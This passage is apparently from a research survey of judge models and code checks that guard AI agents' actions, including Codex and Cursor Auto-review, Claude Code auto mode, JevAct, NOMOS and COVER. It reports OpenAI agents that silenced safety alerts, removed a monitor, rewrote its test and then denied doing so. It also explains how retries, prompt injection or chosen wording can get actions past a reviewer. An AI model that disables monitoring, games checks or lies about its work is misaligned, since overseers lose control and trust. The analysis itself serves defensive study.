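| AmPermBench, only actions the judge read | 91 | 70% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic's figures describe the judge alone, so the comparable AmPermBench figure is 70%. The remaining difference comes mostly from the choice of actions. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

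The 17% is described as a rate on production traffic, but it covers only overeager actions that somebody noticed. It is probably too low for unauthorised actions in general, since an agent could cancel a job whose name is one letter away from the right one without anybody noticing. The 70% is probably too high, since most requests in daily work aren't written to be misread. The true rate depends on how often a vague request leads an agent to a plausible but wrong target, which neither study measures.

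The studies also don't show how well people would do on AmPermBench. A user who knows her own jobs has information that the judge lacks, so she might quickly notice that the agent has picked the wrong one. She might just as easily approve the action because she has already answered dozens of prompts that day. The tester study shows that the judge is better than people at spotting plainly dangerous commands, but we can't assume the same when the difficulty is knowing what the user meant.

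Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the AmPermBench paper, and nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on a later version of auto mode. The judge has changed since April, but none of the additions Anthropic has described would give it information about who owns a computing job.

### Later tests by other researchers

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to re-testing auto mode on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. It used 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and gave each guard both tool calls the task needs and calls it doesn't. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which means changing it to 1,200. Auto mode allowed this change and refused changes to 0 and 0.01.

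Across all the tasks, it let through 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm. A needless look at the user's own data counts as 1, and an irreversible payment to someone else counts as 27. Four other guards that used the same model to make decisions let through 8% to 11%. A fixed list of the tools each task requires, with no restriction on amounts or recipients, would have let through only 36%.

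However, auto mode refused only 4 to 8 of 316 calls that the tasks were entitled to make, while the other guards refused 17 to 102. Its false-positive rate was therefore 1.3% to 2.5%, far below the 31.9% in AmPermBench. The low rate is consistent with a judge that mainly checks for danger, since such a judge would be unlikely to stop an agent from checking a bank balance that the task doesn't require.

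The test has its own weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues had to instruct the agent to propose each call, and could score auto mode only on the calls the agent made. They put these instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a developer supplies. When they put them in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because it treated the message as the user's permission.

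Wu and colleagues also compared auto mode with CARE, a guard for shell commands that applies fixed rules first and consults a judge only when the rules can't settle a case. On the coding tasks with varied dangers, 15.0% ended in harm under CARE, one or two tasks more than under auto mode. On the tasks with hidden file damage, 69.6% ended in harm under CARE and 62.7% under auto mode, but CARE blocked fewer of the matching harmless tasks (2.0% compared with 3.9%). The two guards ran in different agent software, so small differences are weak evidence that one guard is better.

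## Codex and Cursor: fixed limits first, a judge for the exceptions

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox. In the default mode it can read files, edit those inside a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Actions the sandbox permits run immediately. Until April 2026, any other action needed the user's approval, unless the user had switched to Full Access mode, which removes these limits. That month OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends approval requests to a judge model instead of the user.

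Claude Code's auto mode sends most shell commands to its judge. Codex sends only the small minority of actions that need to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the judge. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, launched a similar feature, also called Auto-review, in June 2026.

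### A blocked download

Suppose a user asks Codex to get a project's tests running, and one test needs a program that isn't installed. The agent finds a web page that recommends an installation script, and writes a command to download the script and run it. Codex would then handle the command as follows, according to the product documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*:

1. The sandbox blocks the command because network access is off.
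2. The agent asks for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.
3. Codex passes the request to the reviewer, a separate Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether this action should run.
4. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the written policy and the likely damage. It should deny the request, because the policy covers untrusted code and the user never mentioned this website.
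5. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to seek the same result through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer" alternative. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

The agent might now propose installing the program from the package registry the project already uses. This also needs the network, so the reviewer has to judge this request too, and would probably approve it. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. In the illustration, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions it reviewed. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped for the user after the other three.

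Codex interrupts the agent's work on the user's current request after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. If the reviewer takes too long to answer, Codex reports a timeout and tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't show the action to be unsafe.

The user can also overrule a denial by picking the denied action from a list of recent ones. This permits one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer still checks the retry and is told that the user approved it, but can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

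### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, the text a model generates while working out what to do. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does.

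Unlike Codex's reviewer, Anthropic's judge doesn't see tool results or the agent's prose. Codex's reviewer could read a list of computing jobs and see which ones belong to the user. It could also read an attacker's instructions on a web page, or a persuasive but false explanation from the agent. In tests by people and automated attackers, OpenAI found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. OpenAI doesn't say what misled it, so these cases don't show whether giving the reviewer tool outputs does more good than harm.

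The reviewer doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, so it can't compare a request with the agent's plan. A *scheming* model, one that strategically hides what it is trying to do, could word a harmful request to look routine. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against relying on Auto-review to stop scheming and recommend other safeguards, including separate monitoring of the model's reasoning.

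### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports *recall*, the share of bad cases the reviewer catches. On tests that score one action at a time, recall is 100% minus the miss rate.

| Measure | Result | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for human approval | About 200 times fewer | Codex sessions, compared with manual approval |
| Approval of reviewed actions | 99.1% | Real requests to leave the sandbox |
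| Approval of all actions | 99.93% | The same traffic plus actions inside the sandbox |
| Recall, overeager actions | 90.3% | Synthetic cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations |
| Recall, prompt injection | 99.3% | Synthetic attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data |
| Recall, MonitoringBench (hard set) | 96.1% | Agent runs in which the reviewer would reject at least one action |

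The fall in human approvals measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would cut interruptions to zero. In the illustration, they fall from 720 to three, a factor of 240.

The 99.1% comes from a sample of requests that users had approved in internal sessions in March. If those users were always right, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 0.9%. But people who approve many prompts make mistakes, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct, and some of its approvals may have repeated a person's error. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer would miss, because OpenAI didn't independently label these requests as safe or dangerous.

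The best recall figure, 99.3% on prompt injection, falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the test's labels may therefore be wrong. However, if researchers recheck only the misses, they will find the label errors that lowered the reviewer's score but none that raised it.

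On MonitoringBench, a single rejection in a run counts as a success, even if the reviewer rejected a harmless step and would have allowed the harmful one. A reviewer that rejected 0.9% of actions at random would succeed on about 36% of runs with 50 actions (1 − 0.991⁵⁰). The reported 96.1% is far above that, but it is still weaker evidence of how well the reviewer judges individual actions than the other recall figures are.

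The miss rate of 9.7% on overeager actions and the 17% Anthropic reported in March don't show which company's judge is better, because Anthropic's cases were real actions that an agent's own judgement had failed to stop, while OpenAI's are synthetic.

### The reviewer since April

In April the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning. OpenAI had found that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user meant. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that Codex originally called GPT-5.4 by name, but a change on 16 April replaced the name with the label "codex-auto-review". OpenAI manages the switch through remote settings, so it can probably put a different model behind the label without users installing anything.

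OpenAI may well have replaced the model behind the reviewer since April, so the April error rates may be out of date. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for people who sign in with ChatGPT, but that notice concerns the models users can choose and doesn't mention the reviewer. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a new reviewer or published new error rates over the summer. The one clear change that summer was a new way to turn the reviewer on. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a command-line option, added on 7 August, that lets users hand approvals to the reviewer without editing the configuration file.

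A company that tests a hard limit can keep the same code for as long as it wants. If it relies on a judge that the supplier can replace remotely, it needs to repeat its tests from time to time, even if nothing on its own computers has changed.

### Cursor's smaller judge

Cursor also applies fixed limits before it consults a judge. Allowlists and a sandbox cover many commands, and the judge mostly handles the rest. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak explain that they wanted a small model because the agent has to wait for every verdict. The models that reasoned least were sometimes slower, because a model that struggled to understand the policy could take longer and reach a worse answer. Gomes and McPeak therefore chose a small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision.

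The judge can search the project's folders and read its files before deciding. If the command is "python script.py", for example, it can open the script and find a line that deletes a database. It may still miss harm that the script does through another program, but Caper could detect that harm from its effects.

To test the judge, Cursor collected about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed repeated common actions and labelled the remaining 6,122. Disasters are rare in ordinary work, so the team also generated cases in which an agent reads secrets, changes live data, obeys untrusted instructions or causes large side effects. Whenever the team changed the policy's categories of behaviour, it had to relabel or rebuild the test set, because the old labels were based on the old policy.

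Cursor says the judge blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. As in Codex, the agent receives an explanation and can try something narrower. About 7% of chats in Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once for the user's input. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some business customers who previously had about 40% of actions blocked. But the 40% is a share of actions at a few organisations, while the 7% is a share of chats across all users, so comparing them doesn't show how much Auto-review reduced interruptions.

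The 4% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 1% either, because each rate depends on which actions the fixed limits leave to the judge. If a company widened its sandbox so that harmless commands no longer needed review, the judge would block a larger share of the remaining actions without being any stricter. Cursor doesn't report how often its judge misses harmful actions, so its figures show that the judge rarely interrupts work but not how much harm it prevents.

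### Verdicts that change between runs

Cursor ran the same test cases repeatedly to find those on which the judge's verdict changed, which it calls *flapping*. If the judge allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or the prompt was usually underspecified. For example, a policy might require the judge to block access to secrets without specifying whether a dummy password in a test file counts as one. The team then tightened the instructions until the verdicts became more consistent.

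A majority vote would also make that case more stable, but it would settle on allowing the action, which may be wrong. Repeated runs reveal uncertainty, but a judge can give the same wrong answer all ten times, so finding errors still requires a labelled answer. Ten runs can also miss rare changes in the judge's answer. If the judge wrongly allows an action 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it blocks it in all ten runs and the case looks settled.

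Unstable verdicts matter more for a guard than for a grader because an agent can ask again after a refusal. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt is approved, assuming the verdicts are independent.

| Share of reviews that block the action | One try | Up to three tries | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

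Codex's limit of three denials in a row corresponds to the middle column. An agent could avoid it by making a harmless request after every second denial, since an approval resets the count. The limit of ten denials in 50 reviews, which corresponds to the last column, would then stop it. An agent that spread its attempts more thinly could continue for longer.

These figures assume that the agent keeps retrying after a denial and that the reviewer judges each request without considering earlier ones. However, Codex tells the agent not to pursue a denied result by other means, and a reviewer that sees earlier denials in the transcript may judge later requests more strictly. But the agent also receives the reason for each denial, which could help it word the next request. OpenAI says it monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

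### The objection that a judge is not a boundary

Willison's objection to Claude Code's auto mode, that AI-based protection is "non-deterministic by nature", applies equally to Codex and Cursor. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats this as a fundamental architectural concern. A security boundary should hold no matter what an attacker writes, and nobody can guarantee that a judge model will.

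Even if a developer removed the judge's randomness, so that the same input always produced the same verdict, an attacker could still search for wording that the judge accepts. That wording would then work every time. Code that permits connections to only three named addresses can't be bypassed this way, although it can have bugs.

Even a high catch rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can try many times. Suppose an attacker misleads 100 users' agents into each proposing a harmful action, and each reviewer independently misses 0.7% of such actions, the rate OpenAI measured on its narrower set of injections. The chance that at least one action gets through is about 50% (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰).

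Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that Auto-review gives up determinism for "expressivity", the ability to consider things a fixed rule can't express. They don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. The case for Auto-review is that the sandbox remains the boundary and the judge decides only exceptions that a person would otherwise have decided. OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't add folders the agent may edit, open the network or unprotect any files.

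Without Auto-review, many users would grow tired of the prompts and switch to Full Access. In a July statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often in Full Access mode, with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The model tried to change the variable that stores the location of the user's home folder to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A sandbox that confined edits to the project would normally have blocked this. Sottiaux's account doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode, so we can't tell from it how much safer the sandbox is overall.

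### What an approval gives up

The judge reviews the actions that the sandbox would have stopped. If it approves a command to run with wider permissions, the sandbox no longer protects the user from that command. The weak point in OpenAI's defence is therefore its claim that the judge works inside the boundary.

In the office example, a judge added to the spending cap could only veto purchases, so the agent could make only those that passed both checks. Spending would stay under the cap no matter how badly the judge erred. With Auto-review, the agent can carry out any action that either the fixed limits permit or the judge approves. A mistaken approval then allows something the fixed limits would have prevented, so the worst case depends on the judge.

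The same is true when a person decides the exceptions. In the illustration from OpenAI's internal use, someone would have had to rule on all 720 requests, and any careless approval would have lifted the boundary in the same way. The case for the judge therefore depends on how it compares with a human approver. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, Claude Code's judge caught far more plainly dangerous commands than people did, but that result is not for Codex's judge. A shared judge has the disadvantage that wording that deceives it may work against every user who has it, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes.

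How much protection an approval removes depends on what the agent asked for. Permission to contact one website leaves the limits on files in place, but permission to run a script outside the sandbox may let the script reach everything the user's account can, including private files and the network. Two requests can look equally routine to the reviewer even when one exposes far more, so a developer can limit the damage from mistakes by making the agent ask for the narrowest permission that will do the job.

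An owner who needs a firm guarantee can set Codex to turn off all approval requests. The reviewer then has nothing to review, and the agent has to work within the sandbox. Some tasks will fail, such as any that need a download the owner didn't allow for. In August, after reading Anthropic's test results, Willison still favoured limiting what agents can reach.

### Harm that stays inside the sandbox

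The reviewer sees only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. It doesn't see an agent delete a morning's unsaved work from the project folder or weaken a test so that faulty code passes, because the sandbox permits both. Claude Code had a similar gap in AmPermBench, where some edits never reached its judge, but the gap in Codex also includes shell commands that run inside the sandbox.

The sandbox restricts where an action can have an effect, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted the action. The effect can also spread outside the sandbox later, for example when a colleague runs a script that the agent edited inside the project, or when an automated process deploys it.

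A larger sandbox therefore means fewer reviews, and so fewer chances for a mistaken approval, but more actions that nobody checks. OpenAI advises owners to widen the limits slightly for routine work, by adding particular folders or permitting exact commands such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had a broad rule for Python commands, of the kind that auto mode suspends. One configuration file always allowed the agent to launch a second copy of Codex with the protections switched off.

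Two incidents inside OpenAI show how harmful an ordinary-looking edit can be. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that was searching Slack, the company's chat service, for employee feedback. A researcher had told it not to post there. The agent eventually decided that this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts, and had a subagent empty their recipient lists. In the other incident, an agent removed a safety monitor while moving code to match a reference version. It also replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor's absence. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

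OpenAI already required Auto-review for all internal use of Codex, but neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI has since given the reviewer specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. If the agents made these changes as ordinary edits inside the sandbox, better instructions wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer would never have received the edits. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case (a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate) for every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. That check would apply when the changed code runs, whether or not the reviewer received the edit.

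## Written policies: which clauses become code and which need a judge

OpenAI and Cursor wrote the policies that their judges apply. A bank or an airline usually starts with a document written by someone else for people to read, and has to decide which parts of it code can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, but deciding whether a conflict is "material", meaning important enough to count, requires judgement about the particular case.

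If the firm leaves "material" to code, the code will clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, and the log will show a passed check although nobody assessed materiality. Rhodes calls this error *over-claiming*, because the firm claims that code can settle something it can't. The opposite error, *under-claiming*, is paying for a model call to compare two dates. The firm can see this waste on its bill, whereas an over-claimed condition looks like any other pass. Under-claiming can also reduce accuracy, since a language model may get the dates wrong.

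These errors compound because a clause is safe only if every condition in it goes to the right kind of checker. If each condition has a 90% chance of going to the right one, a clause with five conditions has about a 59% chance of being handled correctly.

### Sorting clauses by hand

For a narrow task, people can sort the clauses themselves. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) sorted the requirements in three policies, for an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. The share was highest for the car (17 of 18), followed by the airline (42 of 51) and the medical agent (34 of 57). Almost all of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Language models wrote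 the medical policy for the study, so its share may not be typical of real hospitals.

The other requirements concerned tone, told the agent not to make things up, set an order for the conversation, or depended on common sense. One airline rule tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code can't reliably detect what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code can check, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This prevents unprompted offers but also blocks a customer who writes "I want something for the delay". A company can make this trade-off only in its own policies, because it can't rewrite a regulator's rules.

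Code checks were useful even with a capable agent. GPT-5, with the full policy in its instructions, broke at least one code-enforceable rule in 20% of airline tasks and 21% of in-car tasks. Turning the checks on necessarily cut both rates to zero, because the same checks blocked and counted the violations. The agent also completed more of the in-car tasks (72%, up from 59%). Its completion rate on airline tasks rose from 68% to 70%, a difference of one task. Hong and colleagues think the checks helped because a blocked agent learned which rule it had broken and could try something else.

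### JevAct: code for records, a judge for conversation

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a guard that divides a policy by where the evidence is. Code checks whatever the tool records can settle, and a judge model answers questions about the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 compiles each policy before the agent starts work, whereas Arbiter's designers divided theirs by hand. For every tool that changes something, Claude writes a set of yes-or-no questions, a formula that combines the answers, and a short program that reads earlier tool results. For the airline policy, it wrote 86 questions covering six tools.

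The airline allows a customer to cancel on any of four grounds: they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers their reason. If the records show an economy ticket booked 312 hours ago, with no insurance and no cancellation by the airline, the program can report a violation with certainty. The judge answers questions such as whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about cancelling, and whether they said yes after the agent listed the details.

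The judge, Kev-27B, is an open model that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If Kev-27B returns a 10% probability that the customer asked to cancel, the cancellation goes ahead.

This threshold keeps false alarms rare but misses many incorrect calls. The researchers replayed 260 labelled airline calls and had Kev answer the compiled questions about each. Kev flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones, a miss rate of 68% and a false-positive rate of about 1%. The replay left out the program, which might have caught some of the missed calls. But 42 of the incorrect calls violated nothing that the compiled questions checked, so even a perfect judge would have missed them. The questions came from the airline's policy, and these calls were wrong because of what the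 customer had requested. A guard built from a policy document therefore covers only part of the stated intent.

The compiler also discards questions that may be useful. If the judge confidently reports a violation on more than 10% of a tool's logged calls, JevAct drops the question, on the assumption that real violations are rare. Yet 39% of the 260 labelled calls were wrong. If agents often make one particular mistake, the filter could remove the question that detects it.

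JevAct returns a flagged call to the agent with an explanation. The agent can revise twice, after which JevAct runs the next proposal without checking it. An agent that kept proposing a forbidden cancellation could therefore carry it out, even though the program had established the violation. JevAct also counts a program crash as no violation. These choices keep the agent from getting stuck, but they mean JevAct's code checks are not hard limits the way a spending cap is.

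### What JevAct's tests found

The researchers tested JevAct on τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The baseline was the same agent in an ordinary loop that runs every tool call immediately. With JevAct, GPT-4.1 solved 46% of the 50 airline tasks in all three of its runs, up from 36%, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76%, up from 72%. Four of the six models improved on this measure and two got slightly worse.

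The gains were larger on 114 telecom tasks, where the agent guides a customer through repairs to their phone service. For these tasks, JevAct adds a check before the agent gives up. The compiler turns the policy into a list of troubleshooting steps, and the judge looks for any that the agent has neither tried nor ruled out. For instance, if nobody has asked whether the customer is travelling, a roaming problem is still possible. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight models, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%.

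However, GPT-4.1 played the customer in these tests, and the telecom gain disappeared when the researchers used gpt-oss-120b instead. The improvement may therefore depend on how a particular simulated customer responds to troubleshooting.

A separate experiment compared parts of the guard on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No guard | 50.0% |
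| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Judge's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

Code alone accounts for most of the gain. Adding the judge solved only two more tasks, which could easily be chance. The second row shows that having to think again did not by itself help GPT-4.1. But with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending back every change helped as much as the full guard did, raising the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%. For that model, the benefit may have come mostly from the second attempt rather than the judge's verdicts.

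### Actions that a policy requires

So far, the rules in these policies have mostly forbidden things. A policy can also require an action, and a guard that only looks for forbidden actions won't notice when a required one is missing. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a guard for an in-car voice assistant that works out which actions are missing. One rule in the car's policy is that whenever the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is more than 20% open. The guard handles it as follows:

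1. At the start of the first conversation under a policy, a language model turns the rule into a fixed form: the action that triggers it, the tool that reads the window positions, the 20% threshold and the command that closes a window.
2. The agent drafts a command to turn on the air conditioning. The latest reading shows the driver's window 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the two rear windows 0% and 10%.
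3. Code calculates the *projected state*, its estimate of the car after the drafted commands have run. The draft doesn't move any windows, so the positions stay the same.
4. Two windows are above 20%, so the guard returns the draft with the exact commands to close them.
5. The agent adds the commands. In the new projection both windows are closed, and the draft passes.

The projection matters when the draft would cause a violation. If the agent also proposed opening every window to 50%, a guard that used only the latest reading would require it to close only two windows. This guard requires it to close all four, because all four are at 50% in the projected state. When code can't predict a command's effect, it marks the affected values as unknown.

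The guard has 25 other checks in code, such as whether a location's identifier came from an earlier tool result or the agent invented it. Some checks produce only tentative findings, and a judge model decides whether to pass those on to the agent. The judge can't add findings or overrule a definite one, so a bad verdict can do only limited damage. But as in JevAct, the agent has a limited number of revisions, and the guard doesn't check the last one before releasing it.

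Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, in a competition on CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants. The organisers ran each of 30 hidden tasks three times and compared the entries with their own baseline agent.

| | With the guard | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in all three tries | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Solved at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Average of single tries | 66.7% | 60.0% |
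| Tokens per try | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Seconds per turn | 19.2 | 3.2 |

In three tries per task, the guarded agent solved four more tasks at least once, but only one more every time. It needed more than four times the tokens and six times the waiting time. It did best on tasks that test whether the agent admits it lacks a capability or a piece of information, solving seven of ten in all three tries. It did worst on ambiguous requests, solving four of ten. Code can check that the agent asked a question and the driver said yes, but not whether the agent needed to ask. The request to "clean up old branches" caused the same difficulty for auto mode.

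*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes another entry tested on the same hidden tasks. Matveev sorted the policy's rules by hand. If the facts alone determine a rule's outcome, he built the rule into the tool, so the command for opening a window takes the air conditioning into account whatever the agent intends. He left the other rules in the agent's instructions. The entry solved 60% of the tasks on all three tries, both with GPT-5.5 and with the much smaller gpt-oss-120b. That is only two tasks more than Bouchekir and colleagues' guard, and the agents used different models. But of the 20 tasks that gpt-oss-120b solved at least once, it solved 18 on every try, compared with 16 of 24 for the guarded agent. One likely reason is that a rule inside a tool applies every time, while a guard that returns a draft still depends on how the agent revises it.

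### Faulty rules from a compiler

A model that turns a policy into code can also write a clear rule that stops the agent from doing its job. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model compiled a policy that told the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Another rule required the customer's consent before the agent could even look up a flight's status.

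NOMOS checks each candidate rule against the list of tools and their fields, without using a model. This check led it to repair or reject 37% of the candidates from τ²-bench's airline policy and 13% of those from its retail policy. It also replays the finished rules on records of earlier conversations to find any that refuse legitimate work. In a policy used during development, one rule refused 96% of the calls it governed in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

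With the final airline rules in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that changed something. The number of such calls also fell, from 353 to 116, although the agent completed tasks more reliably. The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation requirement. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, 36.8% of the original calls were violations. So even a clause that looks mechanical, such as "get confirmation first", may need a person to settle its meaning before a compiler can turn it into code.

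### Whether models can sort clauses themselves

JevAct and NOMOS use a language model to decide what code should check. Rhodes tested whether models can make that decision reliably. He collected 832 separate conditions from six sources: the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees US brokerage firms), the rules of a deployed credit agent, a synthetic set, and two benchmarks whose answers should be obvious. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled every condition as either checkable by a fixed procedure or in need of judgement. With variations in the instructions and wording, they produced about 22,000 labels.

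Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of conditions on which two models agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions it actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

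On the obvious cases, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99. On the 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and FINRA, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. The lowest value was for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o labeled 41 conditions checkable, and Llama labeled 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41. The two models therefore agreed on 123 of the 231 conditions, or 53%. Chance agreement would be about 42%, so kappa = (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.20.

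This kappa is low mainly because the models differed in how strict they were. Their lists were nested, and they agreed almost as often as possible given that one approved 41 conditions and the other 145. On the credit agent's 73 rules, the order of strictness reversed. GPT-4o classed 62 as checkable and Llama 48, and all but one of Llama's were on GPT-4o's list. A firm that chose GPT-4o because it was cautious about regulations would therefore have had the most lenient of the four models for its own agent.

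Of the 24 conditions in the credit agent's rules that needed judgement, Opus wrongly classified 29% as checkable by code, Llama 46%, Sonnet 62% and GPT-4o 71%. Rhodes suggests that these rules sound mechanical because they mention database fields. Under one rule, the agent must not set customer_consent_logged to true without explicit consent. Code can read that field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only show what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

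The 29% to 71% range represents seven to 17 of 24 conditions from one company's agent, and not all 24 are clear cases. The rule-set's grading method assigned 20 of them to both code and a judge, and Rhodes counted those as judgement, so a model that called one of them checkable was partly right. Only four conditions needed judgement alone. GPT-4o got three of those wrong and Opus got one wrong. Giving a mixed condition entirely to code is still a mistake, but there are too few conditions here to estimate how common that mistake is.

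The labels for the regulatory text are also uncertain, because another language model assigned them. Kappa doesn't depend on those labels, but the models' error rates do. To check the results, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Pairs of models again agreed poorly, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48. But all the models now leaned towards caution, wrongly sending 45% to 85% of the checkable rules to a judge. On the separate conditions, two had leaned towards caution and two the other way. Rhodes attributes the change to testing whole rules, which code can seldom check completely.

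More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but didn't make them reliable. After Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the models reached a new consensus on 71 regulatory conditions they had disputed. That consensus was right 58% of the time, while always answering "checkable" would have been right 75% of the time. A different set of eight correct examples raised its accuracy to 76%, though on a partly different set of conditions. A company that uses only one set of examples wouldn't know whether it had written the kind that leads to higher or lower accuracy.

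GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are from 2024, and the provider has since retired the version of Sonnet that Rhodes used. He later added a model trained to reason before answering, and it classified 92% of the 24 judgement conditions as checkable. But that model has only 14 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence of how today's leading models would do.

### Which error costs more

Rhodes's results allow a rough comparison of the two errors. Suppose a firm's agents trigger a million checks a month, spread evenly over the 231 regulatory conditions, and each judge call costs one cent (both figures are invented). Going by the model-assigned labels, the two choices would turn out like this:

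| Model that sorts the conditions | Checks sent to a judge | Monthly cost | Judgements wrongly left to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 342,000 | $3,420 | 74,000 |
| GPT-4o | 823,000 | $8,230 | 4,000 |

GPT-4o's more cautious option costs about $4,800 more and sends roughly 69,000 decisions to a judge instead of code, or about seven cents per decision. Most of those decisions may be harmless, and the judge will get some of them wrong. But the cautious option is better if leaving a judgement to code costs the firm more than seven cents on average. When a firm isn't sure where a condition belongs, it should usually pay for the judge, unless the condition depends on exact numbers or dates.

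### COVER: testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, which uses the models' opinions only to nominate conditions. A condition goes to code only after a working check for it has passed several tests. For the clause on conflicts of interest, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Nomination.** The four models label each condition separately. If all four call the deadline checkable, it goes first in line for the next step.
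2. **A generated check.** A model writes a check consisting of named facts to read from the record and a rule for code to apply to them. For the deadline, the facts are two timestamps and the rule is that they are at most three business days apart.
3. **Structure.** COVER rejects a check that amounts to a single fact such as "the conflict is material", because this hands the whole question back to the model that reads the record.
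4. **Grounding.** The facts must come from fields that the firm's systems write and the agent can't change. An agent's own note that it sent the disclosure on time wouldn't count.
5. **Sensitivity.** Changing a fact must be able to change the verdict. If moving the disclosure from day two to day five makes no difference, the check is useless.
6. **Invariance.** The verdict must stay the same when code rewords the record without changing its meaning.

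If a check fails any test or crashes, the condition goes to a judge. This is safer than JevAct's default, which lets the action through. A language model still reads the facts from the record before code applies the rule, so the result isn't pure code, as a spending cap is.

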